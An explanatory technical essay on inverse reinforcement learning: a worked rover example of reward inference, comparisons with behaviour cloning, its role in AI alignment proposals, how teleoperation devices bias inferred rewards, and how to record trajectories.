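# Collecting human demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, and what small datasets can reveal

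## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person is trying to achieve from recordings of their actions. The methods produce a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and they assume that the person is trying to get a high total score over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score.

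The inverse problem matters because people who do a task well often cannot write down its reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither felt able to specify the weights with confidence. In practice, engineers adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the task is usually much easier.

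### A rover and a patch of mud

In a small example, a person uses a gamepad to steer a rover across a grid of square cells. The rover starts at the west end of a row of five cells, the goal is at the east end, and the middle cell is mud. The straight route takes 4 steps and crosses the mud, while a detour through the row to the north takes 6 steps and avoids it.

A *state* describes the situation in enough detail to predict what can happen next. Here it is just the cell the rover occupies. An *action* is something the person can choose in a state, here north, south, east or west. The *transitions*, or dynamics, give the probability of each next state after each action. This rover always moves in the direction chosen on the gamepad, but transitions can involve chance. In a grid that Abbeel and Ng used for testing, each action had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move instead.

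A *demonstration* is one recorded attempt at the task, and the *demonstrator* is the person who makes it. Much of the literature calls this person an expert, even when no one has tested their skill. A *trajectory* is the time-ordered record of states and actions in a demonstration. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "from the starting cell, go north nine times in ten".

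Suppose the rover receives a reward of −1 for every step and a further −*m* for entering the mud, where *m* measures the demonstrator's dislike of mud and nobody else can see it. This reward function uses two *features*, or measured properties: whether the rover took a step, with weight −1, and whether it entered mud, with weight −*m*. The *return*, which is the total reward along a trajectory, is −(4 + *m*) for the short route and −6 for the dry one. The dry route is therefore better by *m* − 2, so avoiding the mud is worthwhile only if *m* is above 2, the penalty for the two extra steps.

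Many problems also have a *discount*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*. With γ = 0.9, the two extra steps at the end of the dry route lower the total reward by about 1.25 instead of 2, the mud on the second step of the short route lowers it by 0.9*m* instead of *m*, and the break-even value of *m* falls from 2 to about 1.4. An analyst who assumes the wrong discount will therefore infer the wrong dislike of mud from the same drive. The rover calculations below use no discount (γ = 1).

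### Turning the problem round

A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a task with a sequence of choices, consists of states, actions, transitions, a starting state, a discount and a reward function. In IRL the reward function is missing, and the problem is to find the one the demonstrator was pursuing, given everything else and a set of recorded trajectories. Ramachandran and Amir define the problem in nearly the same way in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with the dynamics and the demonstrator's behaviour as inputs and the reward as output. For the rover, the only unknown is *m*.

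The inputs include the dynamics because a choice is evidence only when compared with the available alternatives. If a fence closes off the northern row and leaves no other way around the mud, a drive through the mud is not evidence about *m*. On an open grid, the same recording suggests that *m* is small.

IRL needs some account of how people choose imperfectly. If we assume that the demonstrator always takes the best route, one dry drive shows that *m* is at least 2, and one muddy drive shows that it is at most 2. We would then have to conclude that a person who drives round the mud nine times and through it once has an *m* of exactly 2. It is far more likely that this person dislikes mud a good deal and once pushed the stick the wrong way.

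The usual account is the *Boltzmann model*, which makes better options exponentially more likely but never certain. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × return), where the number *beta* (β) represents how reliably the demonstrator picks the better one. For the rover's two routes this gives

$$P(\text{dry}) = \frac{e^{-6\beta}}{e^{-6\beta} + e^{-(4+m)\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(m-2)}}$$

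With β = 1 and *m* = 3, the dry route is better by 1, so the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. This demonstrator drives through the mud 27% of the time, even though their dislike of mud makes the short route worse for them. At β = 0, each route has a probability of 0.5, whatever the value of *m*. At β = 5, with *m* still 3, the dry route has a probability of 0.993. Raising *m* to 7 while β stays at 1 gives the same probability, because in this model, people are less likely to make a mistake the more reward it loses them.

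The calculation treats the drive as a single choice between two whole routes. In larger problems, the same rule usually applies at every state, using the expected return from each action instead of the return of a route.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had used the formula to infer preferences from choices since the 1970s and 1980s, before IRL existed, and describe two interpretations of it. Economists generally assume the person chooses perfectly but knows things the observer does not, so the choices only look random. Ramachandran and Amir, who brought the formula into IRL in 2007, treated the randomness as error. Both interpretations give 0.73 for the rover, but they have different consequences for a robot that takes over the driving. If the person drove through the mud by mistake, the robot should always go around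 it. If the person could see that the mud had dried out on those days, a robot that always goes around will sometimes do worse than the person did.

### Copying the actions instead

An obvious alternative is *behaviour cloning*, which learns to copy the demonstrated actions without inferring a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) formulate it as supervised learning, where the chosen policy is the one that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability in the states where the demonstrator took them. A rover policy cloned from ten dry drives amounts to "from the start go north, then east four times, then south". Cloning doesn't require knowing the dynamics or assuming that the demonstrator was pursuing a goal.

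The cloned policy works well on the same grid, but it can fail when the terrain changes. Suppose the mud now stretches north, so that going round it takes 4 extra steps instead of 2, while the straight route still crosses only one muddy cell. A planner that has the reward function, with *m* = 3, drives through because the penalty for the mud is 3 and the penalty for the detour is 4. The cloned policy still sends the rover north. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a robot that must cross a city quickly. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the demonstrator never visited. IRL might infer a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot can apply anywhere.

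Cloning can also go wrong when the terrain stays the same, because small errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrations rarely or never covered, where its actions are worse and the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. A method called DAgger corrects much of it by letting the robot act, asking the demonstrator what to do in the states the robot reached, and retraining on the answers, but this requires the demonstrator to stay available.

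Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with direct copying on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. The demonstrator was an optimal policy computed by machine. Their IRL method approached its performance after only a few trajectories. A mimic, which repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell the demonstrator had visited and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other copying methods, which learned one rule of action per region, did better than the mimic when trajectories were few but never matched the demonstrator, because their rules were too coarse. This is encouraging for anyone with a small dataset, but the conditions favoured IRL. The method had one feature for each region, so it could represent the true reward, and it could compute optimal behaviour exactly.

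A larger example from economics shows how inferring preferences can predict behavior that copying cannot. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with so little variation that there was hardly any record of how Danes behave under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what those owners would do under other taxes. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

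IRL requires more assumptions and more computation than cloning. Someone has to supply the dynamics and the features, and most algorithms have to work out the best behaviour again for each reward function they try. The entire inference also depends on a model of how the demonstrator chooses, which cloning does not need. Even then, IRL's main advantage is not guaranteed. Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can fit the recorded behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour once the dynamics change, so a perfect fit to the demonstrations does not establish that the reward will carry over.

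### From a conference abstract to a plan for alignment

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to explain the behaviour of people and animals, and to give artificial agents a reward to work with. Two of their three algorithms required the demonstrator's entire policy. The third worked from a finite set of trajectories, which is what anyone collecting demonstrations by hand has. Ng and Russell called this the more realistic case. In all three cases they found a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions all make the observed behaviour optimal.

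Abbeel and Ng showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as a demonstrator without recovering the true reward. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, and proved that a policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's will earn nearly the same return under the true reward, even if the weights the algorithm finds are wrong. To test the method, one of them drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. For the "nice" style, which avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, the algorithm found a weight of −0.077 on collisions and its largest positive lane weight on the right lane. For the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. As far as Abbeel and Ng could tell by watching, the learned policies reproduced all five styles. They had no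 true reward to compare against, so they could not measure how close the weights were.

That result shows how little data can be enough to reproduce a behaviour. Inferring what a person wants from the same two minutes of data is harder, and in the 2010s some researchers hoped to infer what people want on a very large scale. They worked on *AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The most impressive systems of the time maximised whatever score their designers gave them, and nobody knew how to write human values as a score. Russell suggested IRL as one answer in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In his example, a domestic robot that watches its owner get up, make coffee and then look happy should learn that people value coffee in the morning. Books, films and the web held an enormous record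 of what people do and what others think of it. In its crudest form, the plan was to run IRL on that record and have a powerful system maximise the inferred reward.

In an essay for the website Edge, Russell pointed out that a robot should want to help a person who wants coffee, not come to want coffee itself. He proposed that such systems start with very broad uncertainty about human values and avoid risks, so that they would consult people before doing anything serious. He also conceded that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. The Future of Life Institute published a description of a value-alignment project that was to build on a cooperative form of IRL, one allowing for the limited reasoning of both people and machines.

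The most lasting objection came from Paul Christiano's essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He argues that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, we still wouldn't know how to work out what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour yields a perfect imitation of a human, mistakes included. To do better than the human, a system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and training it to predict behaviour more accurately won't identify them, because an accurate model predicts the mistakes too. The Boltzmann model gives a very simple answer by assuming that people are rational apart from some random noise. Christiano thought that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably fail for designing a city or running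 a company. If he is right, the objection counts heavily against inferring human values from the internet, but much less against estimating how much someone dislikes mud.

By 2022 researchers usually aligned a language model by training a reward model on people's judgements of its answers and then optimising the language model against the reward model. They still inferred a reward from human data, but most of that data now consisted of comparisons between answers instead of demonstrations.

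### Current uses

Sun and van der Schaar argue that this training is best understood as a form of IRL. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition adds that token to the end of the text. These are all known exactly, but the reward is missing and has to come from human data, because there is no formula for qualities such as helpfulness.

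As far as Rawat and Rust know, the largest published use of IRL on records of people's actions is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. They also reported that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Developers of self-driving cars use inferred rewards to predict trajectories and to guide vehicles in surroundings absent from the demonstrations. In robotics, Gammelli and colleagues still present IRL and behaviour cloning as the two main ways to learn from demonstrations.

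A laboratory with a gamepad can collect perhaps a few dozen demonstrations in an afternoon, and three separate problems limit what it can learn from them. The first is ambiguity. If a demonstrator who never errs always takes the dry route, *m* = 3 and *m* = 30 explain the recordings equally well, and a thousand more drives on the same grid will not distinguish them. The second is the small number of demonstrations. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and *m* = 3 will take the dry route three times in a row about 39% of the time, but one who is indifferent between the routes will do so 12.5% of the time, so three dry drives are only weak evidence of a dislike of mud. More drives do help with this problem. The third is wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. Someone whose gamepad stick drifts north, or who hasn't noticed that the rover can cross mud, will take the dry route for reasons unrelated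 to *m*. The method will still infer a dislike of mud, and more recordings of the same kind will only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

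## Choosing a gamepad, simulator or other control interface

On the rover's grid, one push of the gamepad stick is one action, so the person can do anything the rover can do. Most robots' controls don't match their movements this closely. A robot arm can move its gripper in any direction while turning it, but the demonstrator may have only two thumbsticks, or a puck on a desk. Every control interface makes some movements easy, others tiring and a few impossible, and IRL has to infer the person's intent from the resulting movements.

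### From hand movement to recorded action

*Teleoperation* means controlling a robot or simulated body through a device. For a robot arm, the recorded action is usually a small change in the gripper's pose (its position and orientation), and devices differ in how the person produces that change.

On a keyboard, each key moves the gripper a fixed step along one axis or rotates it by a fixed angle about one. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) offers this as one of several ways to control simulated robots over the internet. The actions are discrete, as on the rover's grid, so a slanted path tends to become a staircase.

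A gamepad stick or a 3D mouse controls velocity. The further the person pushes, the faster the gripper moves, and it stops when they let go. Two thumbsticks have four axes and a gripper needs six, so a gamepad uses buttons for the rest. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues found that gamepad users had to split each movement into separate translations and rotations. A 3D mouse, most often a SpaceMouse, is a puck that senses pushes and twists on all six axes, but a push on one axis tends to register on the others. The software in *Quantitative Physical Ergonomics Assessment of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2021) deals with this by letting the person either move the gripper or turn it, and setting the other input to zero. Someone who wants to tilt a cup while lifting it has to do one after the other, and the recording will show two separate movements.

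A VR controller tracks the hand itself. Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, move the gripper at each control cycle by

$$a_t = \alpha\,(P_t - P_{t-1})$$

where *P* is the position of the hand and α is a scaling factor. A quick flick of the hand produces a quick flick of the gripper, and a tremor produces a tremor. Pressing a button re-centres the hand without moving the robot, much as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. A smartphone with motion tracking works in a similar way.

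In *kinesthetic teaching*, the person takes hold of the robot's arm and guides it through the task while the motors cancel out its weight. The robot receives no commands, so there are no actions to record. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, recover them by replay. They reset the scene, give the robot the recorded poses as targets, and compute each action as

$$a_t = p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t$$

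which is the recorded pose minus the pose the robot has reached. This works when the arm moves freely. It can fail when the task needs force, because a gripper pressed against a hard surface stays in the same place however hard the person pushes. Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so when a replay failed they ran it again with a correction for the previous error. The robot then completed the task, but with jerky actions. A leader arm avoids the replay: the person moves a passive copy of the robot, and the copy's poses serve as the commands.

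Kinesthetic teaching has an advantage in such tasks if the robot has force sensors. The survey *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the robot can then record the forces the person applies, which ordinary teleoperation does not convey. The survey also warns that guiding an arm by hand is tiring and can damage fragile sensors or motors.

*Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses no control device. The demonstrator does the task with their own hands while wearing a phone on a headband, and software converts the video into movements of a two-jawed gripper, with a separate rule for each of six types of grasp. The demonstrator has no controls to learn, but the recorded actions are the software's estimates.

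### Simulator or real robot

A simulator saves time mainly between demonstrations, because the user can reset the scene by pressing a button. In a laboratory, someone has to put the objects back, return the gripper to its starting position and check that it is safe to continue. Participants in *Lucid-XR* (2026) collected about twice as many demonstrations in 30 minutes of simulation as in 30 minutes with a real robot.

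*DexHub and DART* (Park, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap. Nine people with no robotics experience used a pair of arms to sort nuts and bolts into boxes, spending seven minutes in a simulator and seven on real arms. They sorted 7.8 parts per minute in the simulator and 3.7 on the real arms, where they also lost time to resets and motor faults. But the simulator had an unusually good display, an augmented-reality headset that placed the virtual robot in the room. When Park and colleagues replaced this with stereo video of the same simulation, the rate fell to 3.6, and with a fixed viewpoint to 2.7. A laboratory that shows its simulator on an ordinary monitor may therefore not double its output.

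Simulators also give the exact state. According to *Human Demonstrations*, part of the documentation for the widely used robot simulator robosuite, the software stores the complete simulator state at every step, so an analyst can compute new features months later. OmniGibson's *Collecting Demonstrations* describes a simulator that can save and restore states. This is especially useful for IRL because the analyst can return to any moment and try the actions the person did not take. With a real robot, measuring even simple facts about the scene requires instruments. *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) used a motion-capture system to record how far a drawer was open.

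Computing costs are small. Agarwal and colleagues estimate $1.92 per thousand demonstrations when four people share one graphics processor, and $7.67 when each person has their own. They assume 120 demonstrations per person per hour and leave out the people's pay, which would be far larger.

The main objection to simulators is that the physics may be wrong in the respect the person cares about. Hand2Robot replays its demonstrations in a simulated scene where a held object follows the gripper and there is no liquid or salt. That is adequate for producing training images, but not for learning how much a person minds spilling. Simulated collisions also break nothing, so people may steer closer to obstacles than they would in a real room, and IRL would then underestimate their dislike of collisions.

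A simulator also lacks touch feedback, as do many real teleoperation systems. It can also be harder to use than the real robot. Participants in the whole-body study rated the tasks harder in simulation, though no more demanding mentally or physically.

### How the devices compare

Li and colleagues had one person demonstrate three tasks (opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing a sanitiser pump) using kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse. After equal practice with each interface, the person recorded 100 trajectories per task on each one, switching interfaces every ten trajectories to keep conditions alike. Li and colleagues then trained a behaviour-cloning policy on each set and tested it 20 times, with half the tests outside the range of the training data.

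Kinesthetic data gave the best policies for the drawer and the glass but did poorly on the pump, where the replay had trouble with force. Mixing kinesthetic and VR data raised success by 20% on average compared with data from one device. On the glass, success rose from 70% to 75%, or one more success in 20 trials. With one demonstrator and so few trials, only the large differences deserve much weight.

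To explain the results, Li and colleagues measured how consistent the actions were. For each recorded action *a* in the dataset *D*, they found the *K* records with the most similar states, averaged the actions in those records, and measured how far *a* was from the average:

$$\text{ActionVariance}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Big(a-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in NN(s,D,K)}\hat a\Big)^2$$

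Here *NN* is the set of nearest neighbours. The same calculation on states instead of actions estimates *state diversity*, or how widely the demonstrations range. In the rover example, north is (0, 1) and east is (1, 0). Across the first moves of ten drives, the action variance is 0 if all ten go north, 0.18 if nine go north and one goes east, and 0.5 if they split evenly between the two.

Kinesthetic teaching produced low action variance except on the pump, while teleoperation generally produced more diverse states. Both properties help cloning. Low action variance is less clearly useful for IRL, because perfectly consistent choices can leave the size of a preference unbounded. If the rover driver takes the dry route in all ten drives, the data put no upper limit on *m*, the driver's dislike of mud. If the driver takes it in nine, the data suggest that β(*m* − 2) is near ln 9, or about 2.2,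 provided that the other drive was a deliberate choice and not a control error. An analyst can't distinguish between the two from action variance alone.

Li and colleagues also asked 12 students, half of them experienced in training robots, to use all three interfaces. The students needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching before they felt confident (p = 0.038). They rated it the least mentally demanding and least frustrating interface but the most physically demanding, and most would choose teleoperation for a large dataset. The physical effort matters less in a small study, which needs only a few dozen demonstrations.

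Vanc and colleagues compared kinesthetic teaching, a gamepad and hand gestures. Eight people gave 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times under the same conditions. On the simple task of picking up a peg, 99.2% of gamepad replays succeeded, compared with 92.7% for gestures and 88.0% for kinesthetic teaching. Kinesthetic teaching did best at touching a measurement point with a probe, which required more turning. It succeeded in 83.0% of replays, compared with 80.3% for the gamepad and 72.2% for gestures. Wrapping a cable was hard with all three interfaces, with success rates of 58.1% for kinesthetic teaching, 53.1% for the gamepad and 48.8% for gestures, but a kinesthetic demonstration took an average of 24.0 seconds, compared with 65.3 on the gamepad and 74.8 with gestures. Vanc and colleagues trained no policies, so they tested whether a recording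 works when the robot repeats it, but not whether a robot could learn from it.

The devices differ more on fast tasks. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people use a VR controller and a SpaceMouse. Success rates did not differ significantly on two slow tasks. People flipped an object in a pan in 31.2% of attempts with the VR controller and in none with the SpaceMouse. They pulled a sheet of paper from under a bottle in 50.9% of attempts with the VR controller and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse. Zhou and colleagues explain that the SpaceMouse smooths a sudden twist into steady motion, so the pan never jolts enough to flip the object. Everyone used the VR controller first, which would have given them practice before the SpaceMouse but may also have tired them. Neither effect seems likely to account for a score of zero. The study recorded success, time taken and people's ratings of each device, but it trained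 no policies and did not log the trajectories, so nobody can use its data to compare the movements.

A VR controller works better for some tasks than for others. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, Aoki and Itadera (2026) counted successful operations in three minutes, balancing the order of the devices across 23 people. People pushed more buttons with the VR controller but turned more knobs with the 3D mouse, because it is easier to hold a small twist of the mouse's puck than to repeat a half-turn of the wrist. They also rated the VR controller as more physically demanding on both tasks. Aoki and Itadera trained no policies either.

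Akash and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations that three adults gave for a task with a cube. The policies succeeded in 86.7% of tests when people had used their own hands, 45.6% with a SpaceMouse and 12.2% with a Quest 3 VR controller. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite order for the SpaceMouse and VR controller. The comparison by Akash and colleagues is weak evidence about the devices because it involved only three people, did not balance the order of use, and compared whole pipelines. The software behind a controller can matter as much as the hardware. In a very small test in the whole-body study, a policy failed all five trials when trained on demonstrations from a control scheme that did not coordinate the robot's base with its arm, and succeeded in four of five when trained on demonstrations from a scheme that did.

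Which interface is faster can depend on the task. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that people can control with a leader arm or with a VR controller and joystick, among other options. People tidied a pillow slightly faster with the leader arm (35.3 seconds against 39.0), but poured from a wine glass faster with the VR controller and joystick (29.1 seconds against 36.9).

The interface also includes what the demonstrator sees. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had 18 beginners use a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Those who saw the hand's real shape succeeded in 320 of 600 trials. Those who saw it as a few points, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 441. A policy trained on the latter group's demonstrations succeeded 46.3% of the time, the worst result among the beginners' groups,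 when its input was a 3D scan of the scene and the robot's joint positions. It succeeded 57.3% of the time, the best result, when it instead received the positions of the hand's points and two points on the mug. An IRL reward should therefore be built from features the demonstrator could see. If the rover's camera does not show the mud, for example, a drive through it is not evidence about *m*.

### Whether the device changes the inferred reward

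None of these comparisons recovered a reward function, and there appears to be no published study that compares reward functions recovered from demonstrations on different devices. *MEReQ* (2024) applied IRL to people's corrections of a robot, which they made with a keyboard for highway driving and a SpaceMouse for pushing a bottle. Because each device was used for a different task, the results cannot separate the effect of the device from that of the task.

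The closest comparable experiment used choices between videos instead of demonstrations. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people 25 pairs of robot paths in a VR headset, on a screen from above, and on a screen from a bystander's position. People picked the same path in two different interfaces only 67 to 69% of the time. When their choices differed, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on a screen. The researchers trained one reward function per interface, and the resulting robots behaved differently. The average closest distance to the person was 1.33 metres for the robot trained on VR choices and 1.20 metres for the one trained on choices from the overhead view.

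However, nobody answered the same question twice in the same interface, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. Each interface also had only one reward function, so chance in training could explain part of the difference in behaviour. The experiment is still a good reason to keep the interface fixed within a dataset.

### A worked case of device bias

Li and colleagues write the problem as

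$$(s,a)\sim\phi_x(\pi_H(s),\rho)$$

where π_H is the policy the person has in mind, ρ is the dynamics, and φ_x is whatever device *x* does to the person's actions before the software records them. They give the example that joystick-style controllers make it easy to move in straight lines.

Agarwal and colleagues had twelve people each use two of four devices on the same four simulated tasks. The gripper turned through a total of 4.18 units per demonstration with a VR headset and its controllers, but only 1.63 with a 3D mouse. They attribute the gap to the way the devices work, since a pose tracker passes on every small hand movement. An IRL method with a feature for turning could easily infer that the people using 3D mice disliked turning more.

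The same thing can happen to the rover. Suppose that holding the stick in one direction is effortless, but each change of direction costs the person an effort *c*, measured in the same units as reward. The short route has no turns and the dry route has two. The probability of the dry route becomes

$$P(\text{dry}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(m-2-2c)}}$$

With β = 1, *m* = 3 and *c* = 1, this is 0.27, compared with 0.73 without the effort. An analyst who knows β but leaves out *c* will infer that *m* = 1 and conclude that the person would rather cross the mud than drive two extra cells, when the person actually prefers to drive the extra cells.

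Adding a penalty for turning to the reward function does not solve this. The data determine only *m* − 2*c*, so *m* = 3 with *c* = 1 fits as well as *m* = 1 with *c* = 0, however many drives the person makes. Even if the analyst finds the right values, a robot that treats *c* as part of the reward will drive through the mud to avoid turning, even though *c* reflects the tiring of the person's thumb, which doesn't affect the robot.

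One remedy is to measure *c* separately and put it in the model of how the person acts, instead of in the reward. To do this, the analyst can remove the mud and ask the person to drive to a cell two steps east and two steps north. Of the six shortest routes, two have one turn, two have two and two have three. A person who finds turning effortless will choose a one-turn route a third of the time, and a person with *c* = 1 will do so about 67% of the time. Knowing *c*, the analyst can then work out *m* from the drives around the mud.

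A second device provides a check. If the same person chooses the route by clicking on a map, turning takes no effort, and they should take the dry route 73% of the time. The check needs a fair number of drives. If they take the dry route on three of ten drives with the gamepad and seven of ten with the map, the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.18), but five of twenty against fifteen of twenty would be hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.004). Agreement between the two devices is less informative than a difference, because both may make the same movement difficult.

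### When the device rules out what the person wants

Sometimes the person cannot produce the behaviour they want at all. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of someone using a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee. They want the cup upright, but the best they can manage is to spill three quarters of it. Jonnavittula and Losey use the Boltzmann model and make the person's options explicit:

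$$P(\xi \mid r,\Xi)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'\in\Xi}e^{\beta r(\xi')}}$$

Here ξ is the demonstrated trajectory, *r* is a candidate reward function, and Ξ is the *choice set*, the set of all trajectories the person could have given. If Ξ includes trajectories that spill nothing, the robot will conclude that the person likes spilling, since they apparently passed those up. If Ξ contains only trajectories this person could produce, spilling three quarters is their best available attempt at keeping the cup upright.

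The robot usually has to estimate the choice set, meaning the behaviors the person could have demonstrated. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person always picks their best option, a set that is too large can in the worst case make the robot certain of the wrong reward, whereas if the set is too small, the robot at worst learns nothing. They therefore build a small set from the demonstrations and versions of them with random errors, fewer joystick inputs, or inputs that change less often.

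They tested this with ten students, who drove a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick and gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. Each task had a built-in obstacle, such as a cup that tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. Standard Bayesian IRL learned to repeat the students' limitations. The new method estimated the true reward weights more accurately and had lower *regret*, the difference in return, under the true reward, between the best behaviour and the learned one.

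This is the closest thing to direct evidence that IRL can infer false preferences from a device's limits, though it comes from a single device and obstacles chosen to cause the problem. The remedy assumes that people demonstrate at the edge of their ability, so if a skilled operator tilted the cup slightly on purpose, the robot might learn to keep it level instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that some kinds of error in the choice set do no harm on average, so it is worth finding out which kind a device causes before correcting for it.

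People can also misunderstand the controls. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out that a seemingly poor action may be nearly the best one given what the person believes the controls do. They estimate those beliefs from the person's behaviour and use them to infer what the person intended. They report that this made the inferences more accurate in a study with 12 people.

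The problem remains when people guide the robot by hand. Someone who pushes an arm closer to a table may accidentally tilt the cup it is holding. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reduces the effect of these accidents by assuming that each correction is about one feature, inferring which feature is most likely, and changing only that feature's weight.

Practice is the simplest remedy because it removes some of these errors before they are recorded, though it cannot help with movements that the device does not allow. Yamaguchi and colleagues required at least ten minutes of practice and 20 successes before recording began. Agarwal and colleagues gave half of their 12 participants a short course of exercises, and those people finished tasks faster and restarted less often. The very small p-values imply that the analysis treated each demonstration as independent, although each group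 had only six people, so the benefit is less certain than it looks.

### Matching the interface to the task

For a reward about routes, such as the rover's, a gamepad and a simulator are usually enough, along with a few calibration drives to measure the effort of turning. Using a real arm is worth the trouble for tasks that depend on force or fine alignment.

| Interface | Suits | Suits poorly | Likely bias in the inferred reward |
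|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Grids and other discrete choices | Smooth arm movements; the slowest of four devices for Agarwal and colleagues | Apparent preference for moving along the axes |
| Gamepad | Steering vehicles; simple picking from above | Precise turning; cable wrapping, which took over a minute for Vanc and colleagues | Apparent preference for straight lines and for moving before turning |
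| 3D mouse | Sustained rotation, such as the knobs of Aoki and Itadera | Sudden movements, such as the pan flip of Zhou and colleagues | Apparent preference for slow, steady movement |
| VR controller | Reaching, pressing buttons and fast movements | Repeated large turns of the wrist | Tremor and drift that look like indifference to path length |
| Kinesthetic teaching | Fine alignment and small datasets; forceful tasks if the robot has force sensors | Forceful tasks without force sensors; very large datasets | Accidental changes to features the person meant to leave alone |
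| Own hands on video | Household tasks, with people who have no time to learn a device | Tasks where the robot's gripper cannot do what a hand does | Conversion errors that look like choices |

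## Recording trajectories so that they can be used

A demonstration produces a stream of stick readings and images, but IRL needs a list of states with the action the person chose in each. If the recording software pairs actions with the wrong states, or discards the drives that went badly, IRL can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

### The recording loop

The software repeats one cycle, perhaps ten times a second. It reads the gamepad, notes the time, sends the action, advances the simulator by one step and stores the result. In Python, with the interface that many simulators share, the loop looks roughly like this:

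```python
obs, info = env.reset(seed=seed)
observations, actions, infos = [obs], [], []
terminated = truncated = False
while not (terminated or truncated):
    raw, time_read = gamepad.read(), clock()
    action = to_action(raw)
    obs, _, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    info.update(raw=raw, time_read=time_read)
    observations.append(obs)
    actions.append(action)
    infos.append(info)
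```

An *observation* is whatever the simulator reports, which may be the full state or only a camera image. The loop stores one observation before the first action and one after every action, so a trajectory with *T* actions has *T* + 1 observations. For example, the rover's dry route has 6 actions and 7 cells.

The open-source library imitation, which implements several IRL algorithms, takes trajectories in this layout. Its documentation page *Trajectories* defines a trajectory as four fields: `obs`, with *T* + 1 entries; `acts`, with *T*; `infos`, an optional list of *T* dictionaries for any other data; and `terminal`, which is true if the last observation is a genuine end state. Timestamps and raw stick readings can go in `infos`.

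The extra observation is easy to lose. The sample loading code in *Demonstrations*, part of the documentation for the robot simulator ManiSkill, drops it because most learning methods don't use it. On the rover's grid, that last observation is the only one in which the rover is at the goal. Simulators that reset themselves cause a related error. They return the first observation of the next attempt in place of the last observation of the current one, so the final move appears to send the rover back to the start. RLinf's *Data Collection* describes a recorder that handles this correctly.

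### What to save

| What to save | How often | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw device reading and its time | Every step | Redoing any rounding or time shift |
| Action sent and action executed | Every step | Separating the person's choice from its effect |
| Simulator state | *T* + 1 times | Computing new features and replaying from any point |
| Seed and reset settings | Every demonstration | Recreating the starting conditions |
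| Success label | Every demonstration | Marking failures without deleting them |
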